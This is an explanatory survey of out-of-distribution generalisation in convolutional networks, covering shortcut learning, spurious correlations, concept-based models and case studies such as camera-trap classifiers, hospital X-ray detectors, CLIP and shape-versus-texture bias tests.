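# Out-of-distribution generalisation in convolutional networks, and whether concept-level representations help with unseen attributes

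## What it means to generalise outside the training distribution

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model made of layers that apply the same small learned filters at every position of a picture. CNNs tend to do well on images from the same source as their training images (in-distribution images). Their accuracy often drops on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a source that differs in some stated way. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to keep labelling images correctly after such a change. One proposal for improving it is to train the network to recognise properties that people have names for, such as wing colour or beak shape, before it identifies the object.

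### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters a CNN as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters. A filter that covers five by five pixels has 25 weights for each of the three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. The sums form a new grid that maps where the filter's pattern occurs. A filter with positive weights for red and negative weights for blue gives a map of the red areas, while another might pick out vertical edges. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, so its outputs depend on larger areas of the picture and on combinations of patterns, such as two edges that meet in a corner. After several such layers, usually with steps in between that shrink the maps,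 a final layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the remaining values, and the network picks the label with the highest score.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a collection of labelled images. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ turns each answer into a number, small if the correct label got a high score and large if it did not, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss over the $n$ training images:

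$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f$ the network. This is usually called empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in the formula represents why an image has its label, so any $f$ with a low average loss is acceptable.

Developers then check the network on a test set split off at random before training. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good score on this test as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from the same distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that this limit follows by definition, because the average includes only in-distribution images and so leaves OOD performance undetermined.

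In practice, in-distribution accuracy is often informative about OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on altered versions of standard photo collections, on satellite images and on wildlife pictures, and found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher OOD accuracy. They found a weaker relationship on some artificial image corruptions and on tissue slides from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relationship broke down on handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the label, when some of the labels were wrong. It returned when training stopped early enough that the networks did not fit the wrong labels.

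### Two rules that fit equally well

Suppose a training set contains only red circles and blue squares, labelled "circle" and "square", and the network is then tested on a blue circle. It could classify the image by shape or by colour, since both rules fit the training data.

| Image | Colour rule: red means "circle", blue means "square" | Shape rule: round means "circle", cornered means "square" |
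|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training and held-out test) | circle | circle |
| Blue square (training and held-out test) | square | square |
| Blue circle (new) | **square** | **circle** |

Both rules have zero error on the training set, and also on a held-out test set, because that set too consists of red circles and blue squares. A million more images from the same source would not change this. So we cannot tell from the data alone which rule the network will learn, or even which one its developers wanted. The colour rule fails only because we want the network to predict shape. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example and notes that a network that relies on colour will generalise well if the goal is to predict colour.

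*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It describes the possible decision rules as nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data, only some of those also fit a held-out test from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the source changes. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-source test because of a correlation in the data and fails once that correlation breaks. In the paper's toy experiment, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A small fully connected network (one without shared filters) learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes. A CNN would not learn this shortcut, because it applies its filters identically everywhere, but convolution does not prevent shortcuts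 based on colour or background. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass and miss them on a beach. They stress that such a network does generalise, but in a direction nobody intended, just as the colour rule extends to the blue circle and classifies it as a square.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between training data that fit both rules equally well and training data that favour the colour rule, a difference that matters for any remedy. In the original example, both rules fit equally well, so which one a network learns can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. They trained networks that differed only in such choices and found that networks with equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Suppose instead that one circle in ten is too smudged for its shape to be readable. The colour rule still makes no errors,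 but a network using the shape rule has to guess on the smudged images. Minimising average error then favours colour, and more data from the same source will not help. D'Amour and colleagues mention a real counterpart, a CNN for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can have the lowest achievable average error on one source, be nearly perfect there, and still fail on another.

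The link between red and "circle" is a spurious correlation, which in this field means that a feature and the label are linked in the training data but not in the situations the classifier is meant for. Statisticians instead call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, even if it is perfectly dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine learning literature and found very few papers with a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it did not carry over to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm. The definition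 used here is about carrying over to new data, so whether a correlation is spurious depends on the classifier's purpose, and ink marks are an acceptable cue for a program that only ever sees images after the doctor has marked them.

### Five kinds of change

"Out of distribution" covers changes that have little in common, and a network may cope with one and fail on another.

| Change | Circle-and-square version | Can "unseen attribute" mean this? |
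|---|---|---|
| New conditions | The same red circles and blue squares, in dim light or through another camera | No |
| Broken spurious correlation | Circles are now red or blue equally often | No |
| New combination of known values | A blue circle, when every training circle was red | Yes |
| Value outside the trained range | A green circle | Yes |
| Attribute never labelled | The answer now depends on whether the outline is dashed, which no training label recorded | Yes |

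An attribute is a property that varies between images, such as colour, and an attribute value is one setting of it, such as red. "Unseen attribute" can therefore refer to three different situations, and a claim that a method "handles unseen attributes" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

A change in conditions, such as a new camera, can reduce a network's accuracy even when the objects stay the same, if the network had learned to use the old conditions as a cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that this happens even with traces that people can barely see. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so the camera settings carry some information about the content. To test whether networks exploit such links, they recompressed the images in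 ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied how often an image got its class's setting. As the link grew strong, a CNN trained on these images lost accuracy on the original test photographs and gained accuracy on test photographs compressed according to the same scheme.

The blue circle belongs in two rows of the table, depending on what the training set contained and what the network has to report. Studies of spurious correlation usually test only one attribute and often leave a few counterexamples in the training data. If half of all images are circles and one circle in a hundred is blue, the colour rule still scores 99.5% on average while getting every blue circle wrong. Studies of compositional generalisation (correct prediction on new combinations of values that each appeared in training)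 remove the combination altogether and usually test every attribute. The missing combination can still cause errors after red squares are added to the training set. Red squares rule out the colour rule, because red now goes with both labels, but the rule "circle only if both red and round" fits every training image and still calls the blue circle a square.

Wiles and colleagues define an unseen value as one with zero probability in training and a positive probability at test. They also require training to include at least two other values of the same attribute, so that a network that has never seen green, for example, has some chance to learn that colour does not matter. Naming green is much harder than ignoring it. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of more than 5,000 models trained to report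 all the attributes of an image. The tests varied in how many attribute values a test image was guaranteed to share with its closest training image. When the values themselves were new, no model generalised properly on any dataset, perhaps unsurprisingly, since training never rewarded a network for giving those answers. Nearly all the models were perfect in-distribution, and between these two extremes accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values.

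A model that reports only colour and shape has no output for an unlabelled attribute such as "dashed". The network may still contain information about that attribute, but someone has to find it and name it.

The two largest comparisons of methods disagree somewhat about how much these distinctions matter for choosing one. Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods and found that the best ones varied with the dataset and the kind of change. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 and found that a method that helps against one kind of change tends to help against the others. They also tested combinations of changes, which occur in real life. These were typically harder than single changes, although one difficult change could outweigh the rest. Neither comparison included networks trained on named concepts, so neither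 settles whether the concept proposal works.

### Concepts and captions

A concept is a human-named property, such as "round" or "yellow crown", that developers train a model to represent or try to read out of it afterwards. (Some papers use the word for the whole attribute: in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), "colour" is a concept and "red" a concept value.) The proposal is to supply labels for concepts as well as for objects. In its strictest form, the concept bottleneck model, the network predicts the object from the concepts alone. It is reasonable to expect this to work. Many bird species share a wing colour, so a network that must report wing colour is trained on examples of it from many different birds against many backgrounds, and a rule based on one habitat should stop working. An unfamiliar bird would then be a new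 combination of familiar concepts. But if every training image is a red circle or a blue square, as in the circles and squares example, the label "round" is true exactly when "red" is, and the network can predict "round" from colour. Concept labels can therefore help only to the extent that the concepts vary independently in the labelled images.

A vision-language model is trained on pairs of images and captions and can score how well an image matches a text. To classify an image with CLIP, a widely used example, one writes each candidate label as text and picks the label whose numerical code is most similar to the image's.

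Vision-language models such as CLIP are trained on far more varied images than a CNN trained on a single dataset, but they can still rely on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that larger datasets would be enough to prevent this, and most later evidence supports them. Jeon and colleagues found that CLIP and several models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o (2024), did well on simple synthetic pictures and much worse on complex real ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns from real images, and even the best models often relied on them. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP did better than chance on new combinations of attribute values but was far from reliable.

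### What different studies can show

The simplest kind of study tests a trained network on images from a new hospital, a new forest or a new web collection and measures the drop in accuracy. This can show that the network fails under realistic conditions, and by how much. It seldom identifies the cause, because the camera, the lighting and the mix of objects all change together. A more targeted test presents conflicting cues, such as a blue circle, and checks whether the network classifies by colour or by shape. This shows which cue that network relies on for those images, but not how often the cues conflict in ordinary use.

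Controlled experiments build images from known attributes and withhold chosen combinations from training. Because the experimenter varies one thing at a time, these experiments can support causal claims about the training data, but their images are much simpler than photographs. Mathematical theory can prove which rule training will favour, or when an unseen combination is predictable at all, for networks and data that satisfy its assumptions. Trials of remedies train two kinds of model on the same data and compare their performance after the same change in the images. Better performance is evidence only about that kind of change, because a model that copes with new backgrounds may still misidentify a new colour.

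Contrastive evaluation, a category described by D'Amour and colleagues, is particularly useful for concept models. It involves changing one thing in an image and checking how the output responds. If a bird's crown is repainted, for example, the crown-colour output should change and the others should not. Other experiments replace a predicted concept with the correct value by hand and measure whether the final label improves, which tests whether the model uses its concepts as their names suggest. Some experiments also give the network unlabelled images from the new source. A few unlabelled blue circles are enough to show that a colour and a shape don't always occur together, but not which of the two the word "circle" was supposed to mean.

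## Observations: trained networks on new places, hospitals and web images

### Camera traps

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are cameras left outdoors that take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Each trap stays in one place, so its pictures share nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used such pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to measure how well a network performs on pictures from a new place.

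They picked 20 cameras in the American Southwest, which together had taken 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, or of nothing at all when wind had set off the camera. Keeping to one region kept the species and the vegetation much the same. They took a CNN that already knew ImageNet and trained it further on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten cameras, and on pictures from nine cameras at new locations. Empty pictures do not count in these results:

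| What the network received | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, and a burst of frames counts as right if any frame is right | 5.52% | 12.06% |

The error rate more than doubled in every row. The mix of species probably does not explain this, because it was similar overall in the two test sets. More pictures from the same ten places would not have helped much either. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed about 20 times as many examples of an animal to reach the same error rate at a new location as at a known one, although the trend lines behind that estimate fit the data loosely.

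Cropping removes most of the background and cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11 (second row), but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations, so the background may not explain the whole gap. A crop keeps some background, and the lighting, camera model and typical viewing angle also differ from place to place. Each location also had its own mix of species, so during training the background gave some information about which animal was likely to appear. The experiment does not show how much the network used that information.

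Locating animals transferred to new places better than identifying them did. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around the animal. On a standard measure of detection, these scored about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when the detector could use its most confident frame from each burst.

Moving a network to another region is harder still. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, note that accuracy in some cases "falls off catastrophically", partly because the backgrounds differ and partly because the new region has species absent from the training data. A network cannot name a species it has no output for, so the second problem is not really a failure to generalise. Researchers still treat generalising across regions as an open problem, and *WildIng* (2026) tests a proposed remedy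 on the pictures from the American Southwest and others from the African savanna.

### Pneumonia at another hospital

In medicine, the counterpart of a new location is a new hospital. Medical studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

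Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, the two training hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One clue was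 a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from an inflated score at the hospitals that supplied the training data. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score in Indiana was no worse than these, or than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on just one of the hospitals got there. A buyer who relied on the 0.931 would have badly overestimated the network, even though pooling the data had not obviously made it worse at recognising pneumonia.

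Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
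| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. Unequal rates raised the score at the training hospitals in every case, which is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker. Scores there fell as the rates diverged, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error for the best and worst networks overlapped.

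Training and testing within a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a CNN could distinguish the two departments' scans perfectly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a CNN could also use the make of the scanner as a cue for pneumonia.

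### How the COVID-19 shortcut came to light

Many developers of early COVID-19 detectors took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as red predicted "circle" in the earlier example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from websites and the figures of scientific papers with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For their second, seemingly fairer dataset, they took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain.

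Networks trained on each dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same source. When they were tested on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, losing about half of the advantage over guessing. This drop occurred even though all the images came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that it didn't arise because large networks are especially prone to shortcuts. The gap also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because the labels might have meant different things, since a patient can test positive for the virus and still have a normal X-ray.

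To find out what the networks were using, the researchers computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is medically relevant, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. This showed that the datasets contained both real signs of disease and misleading cues.

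Neither method proves that the markers affected the detector's output, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images by hand. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive patient it fell only slightly, to just under 99%, so the detector was also using something else. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The marker swap is much more convincing evidence than the fall in AUC, because only the marker had changed.

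A good score at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts either. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to sit differently in the frame from patients without it, so a detector could use their position as a cue in either place. Some of the remaining 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that has learned to look for the tube could do well at every hospital, but it would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis do not yet have a tube.

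DeGrave and colleagues suggested better data collection and more informative labels, such as a score for how much disease is visible in the lungs. Such labels are a step towards the concept proposal, since they train the network to predict what a doctor sees as well as the diagnosis.

### Are newer medical models better?

Moderate losses at new hospitals are still common. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six models that their developers had tested on both internal and independent data. All six did worse on the independent data, usually by a small amount. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a larger review in which almost a quarter of the studies reported a substantial loss, meaning more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guide also notes that only a minority of medical AI systems are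 tested on independent data. These figures don't show whether the models relied on shortcuts, because accuracy can drop for other reasons and a model that relies on a shortcut can still keep its accuracy.

Studies of tissue slides have measured the misleading information more directly. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so each medical centre's slides have a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks that other developers adapt for particular diagnoses. All ten strongly represented the medical centre in their internal codes for the images, and the centre could be predicted from these codes more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer could.

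A network may not use all the information it contains, but the errors of cancer classifiers built on these models could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same centre, as one would expect if the look of the slide influenced the diagnosis. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models gave biological features more weight than misleading ones, and only slightly. It also describes a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Those trained on more data tended to do better, but correcting for staining and for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance.

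Recent evidence on chest X-rays is patchier but also suggests that models rely on shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a large image-and-text model on telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the properties that most influenced its answers was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like the ink marks around skin lesions, these are signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient. *RoentMod* (2025) used artificially edited X-rays to test networks that diagnose several conditions at once, and concluded more cautiously that they "may use shortcut learning".

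Some of this may be due to the data rather than the networks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests models across four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), no network design was consistently robust in a test on the same four collections, and the datasets mattered more than the design. An earlier study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports this. It checked whether a network could separate COVID-19 cases from other patients by image sharpness or contrast. A network could do so in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

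That is encouraging, but it rules out only two shortcuts in the three collections. One of the collections supplied the positive Valencia images that DeGrave and colleagues used, and combining those images with negatives from a different archive still led to a large drop in performance.

### Does web-scale training remove the problem?

The camera-trap network learned from images from ten places, whereas CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP does better than networks trained on ImageNet on drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) and on paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R). These tests are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but less clearly so for CLIP, because the web has many drawings.

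Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP's training data already contained images like those in its tests. They studied LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train an open version of CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP classified about 35% of drawings correctly when the training data contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when it contained a copy.

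This is only a correlation, since a drawing with many close relatives on the web may also just be an easy one. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$ by comparing the numerical codes that a CLIP model assigns to them. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set $D_{\text{ImageNet}}$:

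$$s^*(t) = \max_{x \in D_{\text{ImageNet}}} s(t,x)$$

They then deleted every web image $x$ for which $s(t,x) > s^*(t)$ for some test image $t$. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, they deleted every web image with a similarity above 0.6 to that drawing. The remaining web images are no closer to any test image than the closest ImageNet photograph is, so CLIP no longer has the advantage of near-copies.

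The retrained models lost some accuracy on some of the tests but remained strong overall. Close matches between training and test images therefore cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success, and something else about the web data must contribute. The quantity of data does not seem to explain it either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a quarter of the collection, 100 million images chosen for their similarity to six common tests, was enough to match the original performance on those tests.

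The procedure removes training images that are too similar to a particular test image, but it does not remove all drawings, so the experiment does not show that CLIP could recognise drawings without having seen any. A drawing of a violin in another style could stay in the training set, as could drawings of thousands of other things. CLIP may still be combining familiar styles with familiar objects, which would be useful but less impressive than coping with an entirely new style.

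### Animals in unusual surroundings

Drawings test a change of style, and a model may handle that well while still relying on the background. CounterAnimal, a 2024 collection of real photographs, tests for this reliance. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with pictures from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife. One part shows the animals in their usual habitat, and the other shows them somewhere unusual, such as a polar bear on grass. The pictures are unedited, so a poor result cannot come from pasting an animal onto a new background.

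The collection exposed weaknesses in CLIP that the usual ImageNet tests had missed. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) points out that the collection's makers designed it specifically to challenge CLIP. CLIP's errors on it show that web-scale training leaves some reliance on backgrounds, but not how often this matters for ordinary photographs. They are also a poor basis for ranking CLIP against other networks, which might fail on different pictures.

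*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could distinguish spiders from crabs. CLIP was right about only 42% of the spiders pictured on a beach, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the beach seems to have pushed it towards "crab". The paper also found that CLIP had learned features of the animals themselves, which it could have used to get the answer right.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into a harsher test. It repeats the red circle and blue square setup with real photographs of two similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. A classifier is trained on pictures in which each animal appears against only one kind of background, for example snow for one and grass for the other, and is then tested with the backgrounds swapped.

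Newer evidence suggests that scale reduces the problem but does not solve it. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether several versions of CLIP could separate genuine examples of a class from misleading images. The CLIP models relied on spurious cues less than simple linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But the CLIP models did worse than the linear classifiers when a label had two meanings, such as "crane", or when an image contained misleading written text. The audit found more than 220 failures of these kinds. Together with the poor results of large vision-language models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, this makes it unlikely that more web data alone had removed shortcuts by 2025. These results do not cover models released since then, which may do better or worse.

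### Why the cause is hard to isolate

*From Adults to Children* (2026) tested how well foundation models for chest X-rays transfer from adults to children. Most of the children's images came from different datasets than the adults' images, so a drop in accuracy could come from the patients' age or from how the images were taken. Most of the models also differ in design, size and training data, so differences between their results could come from any of these. The paper therefore reports its results as associations.

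A network's performance sometimes drops on new images even when the hospital is the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network on two sets of COVID-19 X-rays from one institution, the second of which continued for almost a year longer. The network's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. To look for the reason, they retrained the network in several ways and redrew its training set 200 times.

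A drop may not mean that the network is worse at its task. Zech and colleagues note that a network trained on carelessly labelled images can do better at a new hospital than at its original one, if the new hospital's images are clear cases that a doctor has labelled by hand. By the same logic, a competent network can appear to fail because the new hospital includes more borderline cases or uses a stricter definition of the disease. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

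Covering parts of the image can help narrow down the cause. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* applied this test to several kinds of medical image and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. In photographs of the eye, used to detect glaucoma, the accuracy figures showed no such evidence. The network may still have used a misleading cue, because such a cue can lie in the part of the eye that a doctor would examine, and covering the rest of the image would not remove it.

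## Conflicting-cue tests: which feature a network relies on

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur point to the same label, so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. Conflicting-cue tests, such as the one with the blue circle, use images whose cues point to different labels, so the network's answer can show which cue it followed.

The best-known tests of this kind put shape and texture in conflict. Researchers had often assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for people's judgements about shapes. So shape affects what the network computes, but this leaves open whether shape determines the label when another cue conflicts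 with it.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested silhouettes and line drawings, which have a shape but almost no texture. CNNs did much worse on them than people did. This could be because CNNs need texture, or because their training set of colour photographs contained nothing like a line drawing. To separate these explanations, the researchers wanted images that still resembled photographs but had contradictory shape and texture cues.

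The study used 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. It also used 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were usually close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they showed many copies side by side, such as a mass of bottles. The study included only images that all four of its networks classified correctly.

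They then merged the images in pairs by style transfer, a technique that adjusts the pixels of a picture until it matches two others in different ways. The new picture has to match the object photograph in what a CNN's filters detect at each position, which keeps the outline and the main parts in place. It has to match the texture image only in which patterns tend to occur together. To measure this, the technique multiplies the outputs of two filters $i$ and $j$ at every position $p$ and adds up the products:

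$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here $F_i(p)$ is the output of filter $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions in the image, $G$ records that grey areas tend to have wrinkles, but not where the wrinkles are.

One of the merged pictures had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, had labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the merged picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

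The full test had 1,280 merged pictures, including some whose shape and texture came from the same category, which the researchers left out of the analysis. If a network gives the label of the shape $n_s$ times and the label of the texture $n_t$ times, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither cue do not count. A network that picks the shape for 20 pictures, the texture for 80 and something else for 100 has a shape bias of 20%.

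| Who or what classified the pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The ten people in this test saw each picture for a fraction of a second and had no instruction to favour either cue. The researchers told another ten to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but these participants still often chose the shape. In a further experiment, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. The CNNs' preference for texture was weaker with these images, so the percentages partly depend on how the conflicting images are made.

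### Training on images with useless texture

The networks may have relied on texture because texture was enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues examined a CNN that could only add up evidence from 9×9-pixel patches, which are too small to contain the outline of most objects. Its five best guesses still included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

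The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that textures such as fur or bark no longer predicted the label. The object's outline usually survived. When both networks were trained and tested on these stylised images, the patch-based network's score dropped to 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The researchers used a different style-transfer technique for the training images than for the shape-bias test, so familiarity with one technique's artefacts is unlikely to explain the increase.

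The network's design had not changed, so convolution does not force a network to prefer texture. Other evidence also points to training. According to a peer review of a later texture-bias study, published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020), CNNs could learn to classify by shape as well as by texture, and data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) had a central role in which they preferred.

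Training ResNet-50 only on stylised images strengthened its shape bias but cut its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Its error score on a standard set of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on ordinary and stylised images together lowered the score to 69.3. Later work reviewed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suggests that stylised training can improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

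### Many of the merged pictures are hard to recognise

Style transfer was meant to avoid the problem with line drawings but only reduced it. The merged pictures are still unlike anything in ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and CNNs had trouble with a substantial fraction of them. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let CNNs choose from all their labels. The average network named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so the networks' first choice matched neither cue in about three quarters of them.

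The usual procedure hides this because it considers only the labels used in the test. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and the test has no rabbits, the answer counts as "cat". Restricting the labels raised the averages to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The shape bias calculated from the averages is 16% without the restriction and 40% with it, for the same networks and pictures.

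Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't show how well a network can use either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a network gets worse at texture. For example, they found that lowering the numerical precision of CNNs reduced their accuracy but increased their measured shape bias.

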